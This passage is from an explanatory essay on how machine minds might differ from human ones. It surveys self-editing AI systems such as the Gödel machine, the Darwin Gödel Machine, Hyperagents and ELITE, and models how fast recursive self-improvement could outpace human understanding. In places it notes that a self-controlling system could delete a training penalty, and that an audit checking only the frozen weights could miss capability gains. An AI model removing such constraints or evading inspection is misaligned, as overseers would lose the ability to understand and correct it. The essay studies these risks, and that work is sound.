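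Alternatively, selection may have been unable to produce the trait because it was stuck at a local optimum, had too few generations, or lacked the materials. Proteins working in water are very unlikely ever to build high-performance silicon chips, however useful these might be to a brain. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution here, since organisms often achieve with primitive means what engineers cannot do with the best technology.

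All three answers also apply to machines. Plentiful energy and better materials would mainly allow a mind to be more capable, but a different purpose could also change its concepts. An animal needs to recognise predators, mates and kin. A system that designs proteins does not, but it would benefit from recognising patterns in chains of amino acids that no animal needed to notice. There is therefore reason to expect a machine to have different concepts even if it is not cleverer than people overall.

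### Trade-offs and efficient wiring

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig have studied why humans are not cleverer. According to the University of Warwick's (2011) summary of their research, every gain in memory, attention or intelligence brings a disadvantage elsewhere, so a highly evolved "supermind" belongs to science fiction. Some of the trade-offs they describe come from biology. A wider pelvis would make birth safer but walking less efficient, and a high dose of caffeine often makes people anxious and unsteady with their hands. A machine need not have these biological trade-offs, though it may have conflicts between its own parts.

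Other trade-offs come from the task. Anyone searching for food, a job candidate or an answer must decide when to give up on one option and try the next. Suppose that spending time t on an option yields a total gain F(t), which grows more slowly as t increases, and that switching takes time T. The average gain per second, F(t)/(t + T), is highest at the time t* for which F′(t*) = F(t*)/(t* + T). After t*, staying longer adds gain more slowly than that average.

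In Hills and Hertwig's example, persisting for t seconds yields a gain of F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t), and switching takes 5 seconds. The average gain peaks at 0.104 a second for someone who persists for about 2.9 seconds, and is only 0.04 a second for someone who persists for 20. A drug that lengthens attention should therefore help people who give up too early and harm those who already persist long enough. This fits trials in which stimulants helped low scorers but did little for high scorers or worsened their performance.

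Every design faces this trade-off, because it comes from the problem rather than the brain. But the trade-off doesn't limit ability. A machine that did everything k times faster, including switching, would have a best time 1/k as long and an average gain k times as high. The Warwick summary contrasts human minds with computers on this point.

One of Hills and Hertwig's cases connects memory capacity with concepts. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who complained that he could not remember faces. Each change of expression confused him, because he saw a face as a shifting pattern. Hills and Hertwig suggest that a memory that cannot separate the important from the trivial interferes with abstraction. If they are right, people may have some of their concepts because their memories are limited, and a mind with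 a far larger memory might divide up the world differently. One man's case is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that how capable a mind is and how much it differs from ours are wholly independent.

Selection can also produce very efficient structures. More than a century ago, Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that the arrangement of neurons saves space, time and material. *Wiring Economy of Pyramidal Cells in the Juvenile Rat Somatosensory Cortex* cites the same team's earlier study of interneurons, a minority of the cells in the cortex. The wiring was near optimal in most of the branching trees the team tested. On a larger scale, *Network architectures supporting learnability* cites work on the nematode worm's ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells. Of 40 million alternative layouts, none needed less total wiring than the real one.

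The human brain as a whole does not keep its wiring as short as possible. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* used brain maps of 280 people aged 22 to 30 and found that, in every one, rearranging the regions could shorten the total length of the connections. *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths* had already attributed such layouts to long-distance connections, which need more wire but reduce the number of steps between regions. Single nerve fibres involve a similar compromise. *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation* explains that a layout that uses the least wire is unlikely to also keep every path short.

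Brains therefore look like good compromises between resource use, speed and the number of processing steps. Evolution should produce such compromises, since it refines existing designs through small changes. The evidence makes it less likely that rearranging a brain's parts would greatly improve it, but it doesn't rule out a more capable design. It also has no bearing on concepts, just as the efficiency of a telephone network has no bearing on what callers discuss.

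### The space of possible minds

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who used it in 1984. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) includes even minds that could have evolved but never did. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates minds with software and argues that there are infinitely many. An infinite number does little to support the second premise, which requires minds that are both capable and different. A program given one more number to remember is a different program, but it thinks in the same way.

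Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, draws a map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ too much. Around the dot are minds that may be much smarter but are still recognisably people, then whatever those might grow into, and then everything else. Even if we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim that all of them share some property has about 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has that property has as many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

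The number is less informative than it looks because it counts strings of bits, most of which are not minds or even working programs. The chances are also not independent. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and that one proof covers the entire space. Yudkowsky's advice also limits how far his map of possible minds can support the risk argument. If the space contains a superintelligence that nobody could understand, it presumably also contains a harmless one that explains itself well, and the map doesn't show which of them a self-editing system would become.

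Yudkowsky also writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. In the comments, Phil Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected this argument because ATP synthase is only a building block. He noted that the word "the" appears in every English document, but that does not make *Hamlet* similar to a restaurant menu. The objection is sound, and it also means that a silicon machine need not think differently from a brain just because their materials differ.

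### Kelly's objection

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) denies that there is a scale on which minds rank above or below one another. Nobody can arrange a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, but it is poor at much else. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that human intelligence sits in a corner of a large space of possible minds. He expects AIs to be "extra-human", outside human experience but not necessarily above it. He compares them to aeroplanes, which fly with fixed wings and propellers, unlike any animal.

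Kelly is right that there is no single scale, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a list of scores describes each mind's abilities. One mind is better than another in a clear sense if it scores at least as high on every item and higher on at least one. If each scores higher on some items, neither ranks above the other. This ranking, which mathematicians call a partial order, gives "smarter than humans" a definite meaning while leaving open whether any machine will qualify.

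Kelly doubts that a machine will outperform the brain at everything, because no design can be the best at everything. But that principle applies to designs with equal resources. A machine with far more memory and power might outperform a brain at every task without being the best possible design for any of them. And as Pachocki noted, a machine doesn't need to outperform the brain at every task to be dangerous.

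Kelly supports the second premise, since he expects engineers to invent ways of thinking that exist nowhere in biology. Whether people would lack these altogether depends partly on what intelligence is. Literary Hub's *How Animal Intelligence Helps Us Speculate About the Alien Mind* contrasts two views. On one view, intelligence is a single general capability, so everyone can do every task that requires it, though some do better than others. On the other, it consists of many specific skills, and a mind can lack one of them completely.

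Kelly also argues that, because real machines lack the unlimited time and memory that universal computation assumes, what a mind can do quickly depends on its hardware. He infers that only something very like living tissue could think very much as humans do. Language models are evidence against the strong form of this claim, because they run on silicon and write letters, jokes and arguments that people find familiar. It remains plausible that a mind will favour the kinds of reasoning its hardware can do efficiently.

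### Accident or necessity

Evolved minds could be alike because they share a history, or because only a few designs work. In *Can we design a mind*, Sloman (2002) argues that the space of designs has an intelligible structure, which limited what could evolve. He opposes the view that evolved minds are an unintelligible tangle of mechanisms that happen to work. If so, an engineer starting from scratch would face the same structure, and some features that look like accidents of evolution would turn up again in machines.

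Eyes show the influence of both physical law and evolutionary history. Jacob noted that they appeared many times in evolution, using at least three principles: the pinhole, the lens and the bundle of tubes. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved lens eyes separately, but the two work in almost exactly the same way because the same laws of optics apply to both. The light-sensitive cells point towards the light in an octopus and away from it in a vertebrate because the two eyes have different evolutionary histories.

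Jacob thought that history matters more as things become more complex. On that view, minds, which are among the most complex things known, should depend heavily on their history, and a mind with a different history should be very different. He thought there was practically no chance that life elsewhere had evolved into something that looks human. Kershenbaum, who gives more weight to trade-offs and competition, thinks that even artificial life on other planets might resemble what natural selection would produce. Both had examples from only one planet. The training of neural networks now provides a second process to compare with evolution.

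### Training compared with evolution

Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights to reduce error, shares several limits with natural selection. Each step starts from the current weights and follows the local slope of the error, so training can stall where every small change would increase the error. Training also improves only what the error measures, which is not intelligence as such. Finally, it works within one architecture, since engineers usually fix the number of layers and their connections beforehand, although a self-editing system could change those too.

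Gradient descent is a far more efficient search than evolution because it changes all the weights at once in the best direction, while a mutation is a change in a random direction. In a network with n weights, a small random change alters the error by only about 1/√n as much as a change of the same size along the gradient, and half of the random changes make the error worse. With a trillion weights, the gradient step is about a million times more effective.

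Snyder-Beattie and Dewey report the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. Bostrom assumes 10^25 neurons on earth, a billion years of evolution and up to 10^6 calculations a second for each neuron. Simulating all of that in one year would take between 10^39 and 10^40 calculations a second, or at least 10^24 chips that each perform 10^15. Snyder-Beattie and Dewey add that evolution was a wasteful route to intelligence because it did not select for intelligence alone. Engineers trained language models with a tiny fraction of the computing power in Bostrom's estimate.

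Evolution and training also differ in their intermediate stages. Every ancestor of every living animal survived long enough to reproduce. A language model produces gibberish early in training, which does no harm because nothing depends on the model yet.

Evolution and AI training also reward different things. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *The space of minds*, writes that animal minds evolved under pressure to survive in a dangerous world, gain status, reproduce and deal with one another. Language models first learn to imitate human text, then to earn rewards on set tasks, and companies also select them for keeping users happy. An animal that fails at any one task may die, which favours all-round competence. A model that miscounts the letters in a word faces no such threat, so its abilities are much more uneven. Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with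 non-animal intelligence.

He adds that the contact is muddled because the models take in so much that humans have made. In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits", not animals, because the models are trained to imitate people and what people have put on the internet. Human writing is full of distinctions people have found worth naming, and a network that learns them will predict the writing better. The network might also make its predictions in ways no person would, so only studying its internal workings can show which concepts it uses.

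Training ties a network most closely to human writing in the first stage, when the network is scored on how closely its predictions match the text. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct result however the network reached it, which leaves more room for unfamiliar methods. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's output diverges from the earlier version's. The penalty is one term in the training code, and a system that controlled its own training could delete it.

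## How software minds can be edited, and what self-editing programs have done

It is easy to delete one term from a training program but much harder to know what the resulting network will do. The programs that have edited themselves so far differ mainly in how they deal with this difficulty.

### What software allows and brains do not

A trained model is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, run a thousand copies, change each one differently, keep whichever does best, and go back to the original if none of them improves. Neurosurgeons can't do this with a human brain, because they can't copy it or restore it to an earlier state.

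In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) listed further advantages a software mind could have over a human one. People can think about their own thoughts but cannot observe their neurons or watch a memory form, whereas a program can record every step it executes. Human programmers also have no sense organ for code, so they must reason about it abstractly. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine with something like a sense for code might program better than people do, even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive.

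Yudkowsky made a similar argument about hardware. He estimated that the prefrontal capacity of human ancestors grew about sixfold in five million years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in about 3.9 years (1.5 × log₂6). The comparison covers only hardware, and he granted that intelligence is more software than hardware. Extra chips let a trained network run faster, in more copies, or for longer on each problem, but they do not enlarge the network, which someone would have to expand and retrain.

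Software minds might also pool what they learn. Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to exchange memories and skills directly, in whatever form they store them, whereas people have to put everything into words. Copies of a neural network already share learning during training. Engineers give each copy different examples, each copy computes an adjustment to the weights, and every copy then applies the average adjustment. Since the gradient of an average error is the average of the separate gradients, each copy ends up as if it had processed all the examples itself. The method fails once copies have trained separately for long enough, because they may use the same weights for different purposes. Engineers sometimes average the weights of models recently copied from the same network, but they have to test whether the result works.

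Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a mind inherits the strengths of the computer it runs on. He argued that a real AI would be no more a computer program than a human is a cell. Language models, for example, run on chips that perform trillions of multiplications a second, but without tools they can get the product of two long numbers wrong.

### Writable but not readable

The main objection to the first premise is that access to a network's weights is not much like access to source code. Yudkowsky had in mind what he called a seed AI, a system designed to understand and modify itself. Programmers would have built its parts deliberately, so it would have a design to understand. He described stages in that understanding. At the lowest stage, the system makes its code run faster without changing the method, as a compiler does when it translates a program into machine instructions. At a higher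 stage, it can connect a simple measure, such as how quickly it recalls a useful concept, to the particular algorithm responsible. At the highest, it can connect what intelligence is, without gaps, to its own source code and stored data.

Current coding agents can do much of this with ordinary programs, but neither they nor anyone else can do it with the weights of a large network. Suppose a thermostat program contains the instruction to turn on the heating below 19 degrees. A programmer can change the threshold by changing the 19. A network that learned the same behaviour from examples may have no single number for the threshold. Thousands of weights may contribute to it, and each may also contribute to something else.

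Training avoids this problem because gradient descent needs only a measure of error, not an understanding of what the weights represent. A system can therefore improve its own weights without being able to read them, but it can improve only what it can measure, and it gets no explanation of what it changed. The objection doesn't rule out self-editing, and it lends some support to the fourth premise, because if the editor didn't understand a change, people have no explanation of it to consult.

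### Scaffold, weights and training process

An agent can edit its scaffold, its weights or the process that trains it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes model changes as slower but more stable, and scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse. These three targets also differ in how much anyone can know about an edit before trying it.

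| Target | A typical edit | What people can know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Adding a search tool or rewriting a prompt | What the code does, but not how the model will respond to it |
| Weights | Training on a new set of examples | Which direction reduces the error on those examples, but little about other behaviour |
| Training process | Changing the mix of data or the rule for rewards | What the recipe is, but not what kind of network it will produce |

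Edits to the weights can be small. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that keep learning after release. Some adjust every weight, while others adjust only the layers that rescale signals, or small added components called adapters. A common kind of adapter keeps a square table of weights, W, fixed and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to it. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is eight columns wide and A is eight rows high, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many. Such an edit takes little storage and is easy to undo, but its numbers are no easier to interpret than the other weights.

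The training process is a program, so people can read it. The clearest published case of a system editing a training process is A-Evolve-Training, discussed in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers. The system ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. People set the objective and the range of permitted changes. Then, over four rounds and several weeks, the system proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no human involved. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while its external score was not improving, and it began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000.

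Even when people can read a training procedure, its results can surprise them. Chen and colleagues also report experiments in which a model trained on coding tasks, with a reliable pass-or-fail reward, improved for a while before its performance collapsed in the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Penalizing the model for moving away from its earlier version did not prevent the collapse.

### Rewriting only after a proof

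Self-editing programs have had more trouble judging edits than making them. In the early 1980s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that stored its own rules of thumb as data and could modify, recombine and test them. Ren and colleagues recount in their survey that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. EURISKO had no reliable way of its own to tell good edits from bad ones.

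The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest possible test. His design, which Schmidhuber (2003) set out in *Gödel Machines*, takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine begins with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its rewards, what it knows of its environment, and its own initial code. Its aim at any time t is to maximise

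u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life at time T. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. It looks for a theorem stating that making this rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

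Schmidhuber proved that such a rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. The machine compares the rewrite with leaving its code unchanged and continuing to search, and the value of that option already reflects any better rewrite it might find later. If the axioms implied that waiting was better, the theorem justifying the rewrite would be false and the machine would keep searching. Unlike natural selection, the machine therefore cannot get stuck at a local optimum.

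The drawback is that the machine must ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and a real machine would run out of time or memory long before it reached that limit. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this because, he argued, without a proof of a rewrite's usefulness "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong about engineering, where people routinely adopt changes because they tried them and they worked.

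Nobody can prove that an edit to an agent built on a language model will help, because nobody can write axioms from which the outcome would follow. For example, a test-running tool tuned for one setup can confuse a coding agent in another. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version of the Gödel machine was not achieved until powerful language-model agents appeared. The systems that followed dropped the requirement to prove that an edit would help before making it.

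Even a working Gödel machine could make a long series of fully justified rewrites that no person could follow. It would have to prove that each rewrite was useful, but the new code would not have to be short or readable.

### Testing changes and keeping the failures

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with fixed weights and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. It uses the parent's test logs to identify one feature worth adding, which the parent then writes into a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

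The team ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real faults in Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A human engineer would recognise the improvements. The agent learned to view a file by line numbers instead of all at once, to replace specific text rather than a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

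Two comparisons help explain the gains. When the original agent did all the editing, progress soon tapered off, so the improved agents had become better at editing as well as coding. The process was therefore recursive self-improvement on a modest scale. When the team removed the archive and always edited the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. With the archive, the lineage of the best agent twice included a version that scored below its parent, at rounds 4 and 56, declines that natural selection could not easily have got through.

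The changes also helped models that were not used in the search. The agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23 to 33 per cent.

The method assumes that an agent good at coding tasks will be good at editing itself. That is plausible when the agent is a program and editing it is a coding task. The assumption would fail for an agent whose job was to write poetry, since getting better at poetry wouldn't make it better at coding. One run on SWE-bench also took about two weeks, mostly because the method had to test every new agent.

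### Making the editing procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turned test results into instructions for the next edit. In a follow-up, *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that does the task and the part that does the editing into one program, and let the editing part rewrite both. They tested it on coding, predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, designing reward rules for a simulated four-legged robot, and grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They ran each method five times and reported the median.

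On coding, the new system did about as well as its predecessor. After 100 rounds on the other tasks, it predicted paper acceptances with an accuracy of 0.71, and its score on the robot task had risen from 0.06 to 0.37. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored a median of zero on both. A version that people had adapted by hand to each task scored 0.59 and 0.35, not significantly different statistically from the new system's scores. Self-editing had replaced some human engineering but did not clearly outperform it. The starting score of zero on paper review also exaggerates the progress, because the first agent scored zero only for not giving its answers in the required format.

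The most telling experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving agents in general. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze their editing procedures, and gave them 50 attempts to build an agent for grading mathematics. The researchers measured how much the best agent produced improved on the starting agent. The median gain was zero with the original editing procedure and 0.63 with the evolved hyperagents. Transferring only the evolved editing part gave a gain of 0.62, while transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.10, so nearly all the benefit came from better editing.

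The head start from transferred hyperagents shrank over time. When the system could keep editing its own editing procedure for 200 rounds, runs with transferred hyperagents ended at 0.64 and runs from scratch at 0.61, again not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim that improvements can transfer, but not that improvement is unbounded or self-accelerating. In the main experiments, the model's weights, the tests and the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

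### Choosing changes without scores

Both of these systems decide which agents to build on by testing them. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could improve itself without benchmark scores. Their system, ELITE, first reads its own code, identifies seven weaknesses, and writes a modified copy of itself to address each one. It then checks which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with each other and which are incomplete or needlessly complicated, and combines a compatible selection into a single new version. In one case, it combined a change that made one copy read a command's complete output with a change that made another report whether the command had succeeded.

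The new version only has to compile, keep the required interfaces, and pass a short check of its main functions. If it fails, the system keeps the old version. No version attempts a benchmark task until all ten rounds are over.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a variant that rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs per method.

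| | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0 | 86.7 | 88.3 | 85.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 73.3 |
| Polyglot | 64.0 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 69.3 |
| Task attempts during evolution | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Estimated cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The first row overstates the performance of the two older methods, since they had practised on the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks used for their final scores. They gained almost nothing on the two benchmarks that none of the systems had seen, apparently because selecting by score had fitted them to the practice tasks. ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points on those benchmarks.

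But ELITE's gains were uneven. In one run that the team examined afterwards, the first accepted change raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60 to 81.7 per cent. The next four accepted changes added only five points in total. Two of the five versions were worse than the ones they replaced, and the system had no way to detect this. Without the mechanical checks, the final agent scored below the starting agent on all three benchmarks.

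ELITE doesn't need scores because a scaffold is readable. Its model can detect when two changes would conflict by reading them. Nobody knows how to compare two sets of weights that way, so it isn't obvious how the method could be used to edit the model itself.

### What frozen weights rule out

None of the agents in these experiments changed their models' weights. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares such an agent to a craftsman whose workshop can change but whose hands cannot. A sharper tool lets him do more, but no change to the workshop makes his hands more dexterous.

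Part of the argument is simple arithmetic. Suppose a quality score V starts at V₀ and cannot exceed 1, and round t of revision adds a gain of ηₜ. The gains can never add up to more than 1 − V₀, so they must shrink towards zero. An agent that begins by solving 60 per cent of a benchmark can gain at most 40 percentage points, however many rounds it runs. This is true of any score with a maximum, so the shrinking gains reflect the limits of the benchmark more than those of the agent, which may keep improving after it reaches the maximum score.

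Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that each set of weights W has a ceiling, V*(W), which no scaffold can exceed. They also suppose that an agent can do more below that ceiling by rewriting its scaffold. For example, an agent that writes a script for isolating tests can then check repairs it couldn't check before. If they are right, an inspector who confirms only that the weights are unchanged could miss an increase in ability. They have proposed, but not run, an experiment that holds the model fixed and adds capabilities to the scaffold one at a time. In their data from 401 software development sessions, the amount of changed code falls from one revision to the next, but the same decline appears in records of programmers from before AI tools.

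The results with the Darwin Gödel Machine fit the idea of a ceiling, since the same evolved scaffold helped one model far more than another. But the ceiling holds only while the weights stay frozen, and an agent that writes general-purpose code can write a training script. Zhang and colleagues expected that later versions of their system might do so, but left it out because training a large model takes so much computing power. A sealed test environment also kept the weights fixed in these experiments, and neither barrier is permanent.

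Fixed standards of success also limit self-editing programs. Chen and colleagues divide the field into bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external standard, and open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the improvement process. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed fall into the bounded group. Hyperagents are a borderline case because they rewrite the improvement process but not the tests. A few systems go further, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its evaluators alongside its agents.

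The survey found that, in general, improvement is reliable only where an external check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can distinguish better results from worse ones. ELITE, which appeared four months later, qualifies this finding. It needed no measure of success at the task, but it did need external checks that its code still ran. The survey's coverage is also limited, as its authors acknowledge, because the most advanced work takes place inside companies that publish only part of it. These experiments did not measure everything that determines how quickly such improvement could compound or how much of AI research it might automate.

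### Would a re-engineered mind be easier to understand?

Editing could make a mind easier to follow, contrary to what has been assumed so far. Engineers divide large systems into modules, name the parts, and write down what each one does. Evolution does none of this. Yudkowsky observed that it "never refactors its code", meaning that it never reorganises a working design to make it cleaner. The genetic code has 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, yet evolution cannot easily reassign a spare word, because that would disrupt proteins throughout the organism unless a vast number of other changes happened at once. Programmers routinely make such coordinated changes. A mind that rebuilt itself with foresight might therefore end up tidier than a brain or a trained network.

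A self-editing system also has reason to keep its own design modular, because to predict the effect of a change, it has to know which other parts the change will affect. If 100 parts can all affect one another, there are 4,950 pairs to consider. If the same parts form ten modules of ten, and the modules interact only as wholes, there are 450 pairs inside the modules and 45 between them, or 495 in all. A system with limited ability to understand itself would benefit from that tenfold reduction as much as its human overseers would.

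The code and notes these programs have written support the argument. One hyperagent added a component called PerformanceTracker to its code, with a plain English description of its purpose and a function that compares recent scores with older ones. It also kept notes for later versions, including the remark that generation 55 was accurate but "too harsh" on the papers it reviewed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps every version with its ancestry, so a person can trace when each feature appeared, whereas no comparable record exists for the evolution of any brain.

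These habits probably come from the language models, which learned to program from code people had written for one another. The loops do little to preserve them. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewards high scores, so an unreadable change that raised the score would survive as well as a clear one. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic. ELITE comes closer to rewarding clarity because it checks for needlessly complicated changes, but a language model makes that judgement, and code simple enough for a machine with a large working memory may be far too complex for a person. Modules that suit the machine could also be larger than any human reader would want.

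Efficiency can also work against modularity. When a compiler turns source code into machine instructions, it often removes the boundaries between the original parts so that the program runs faster. Programmers accept this because they keep the source and make their changes there. A self-editing system could do the same, but if it began editing the compiled version directly because that was easier, the readable source would soon be out of date.

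The larger difficulty is that only the code surrounding the network is tidy. A scaffold may contain a well-documented function called "choose the best answer" that only sends the candidates to a language model and returns its choice. The name describes the function's job, but not how the model decides. For the modularity argument to apply to the mind itself, a system would have to replace parts of its network with ordinary programs, or train a successor whose internal parts had separate and identifiable functions. None of these systems attempted either. Zhang and colleagues do suggest that a self-improving system could make itself more transparent if its evaluation rewarded that. Somebody would first have to measure transparency, and the obvious test is whether people who read the new version can correctly predict what it will do.

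## How fast self-improvement could run ahead of human understanding

To predict what a new version of a system will do, people must first study it, and how long they have depends on how soon the next version arrives. The third premise, that self-editing can be fast, therefore bears on the fourth. People may be able to understand a mind if they have a year to study it, but not if it changes every month.

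Arguments about the speed of self-improvement were informal for decades. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed replacing them with return-on-investment curves, which relate a system's effort to improve itself to the improvement that results. Each side could then state which curves it thought were ruled out by historical evidence, such as the evolution of human ancestors or the progress of chess programs.

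### The growth model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research improves technology in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In symbols,

dS/dt = c·L^a·S^(1−b).

S is the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If that amount halves, S doubles. L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a sets how much extra effort speeds up progress. At a = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. At lower values, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

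Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, c·L^a·S^(−b). If a fixed number of people do the research and b is positive, this rate falls as S rises, so progress slows. If AI does the research, L rises with S. In the simplest version, L is proportional to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(a−b). Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if a exceeds b and slows if b exceeds a.

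Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the next three take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 6/(1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. With a = 1 and b = 1.4, the first three doublings take 6, 7.9 and 10.4 months, and each later one takes longer still. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take just under 20 months in the first case and more than 23 years in the second.

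In the second case, research effort would have to grow 2.6-fold (2^1.4) with every doubling of software quality to keep a steady pace, but better software only doubles it, so progress slows. In the first case, effort needs to grow only 1.4-fold, so doubling it makes the next doubling of quality arrive sooner. Machines do all the research in both cases, so the difference comes from how quickly improvements become harder to find. Good's argument lacked an assumption about that rate.

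Nothing real becomes infinite, so the first case must break down before month 20. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the distance to the limits of software efficiency as one of three factors that determine the course of such an explosion. The other two are the initial speed-up from automating research and the returns to research after that.

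### Computing power and experiment time

The equation leaves out computing power. AI research depends on experiments, which need chips and time however clever the researcher is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined two such bottlenecks. Training a system from scratch takes months, and testing an improved algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. They concluded that possible workarounds could still allow a runaway feedback loop. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the computing power that experiments need.

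Software quality in the first case would still rise quickly if training had a minimum time. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The doublings then take 6, 4.2, 3, 3, 3 months and so on, and the first ten take 34 months instead of 20. Software quality no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still rises a thousandfold in under three years.

A shortage of computing power could matter more. If AI makes a share p of the research k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times as fast, a formula programmers call Amdahl's law. Making 80 per cent of the work eight times faster speeds up the whole 3.3-fold. Even if that 80 per cent took no time, the whole would be only five times as fast. How much this limits the speed of research depends on whether better-chosen experiments can make up for running fewer of them. Cunningham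 and colleagues describe the one attempt to estimate this as inconclusive.

### How much of the research AI can do

The assumption that L rises in step with S holds only if AI can do nearly all of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI, and the company suspects that this is also too high. METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do on their own, had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options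 for the company's staff surveys.

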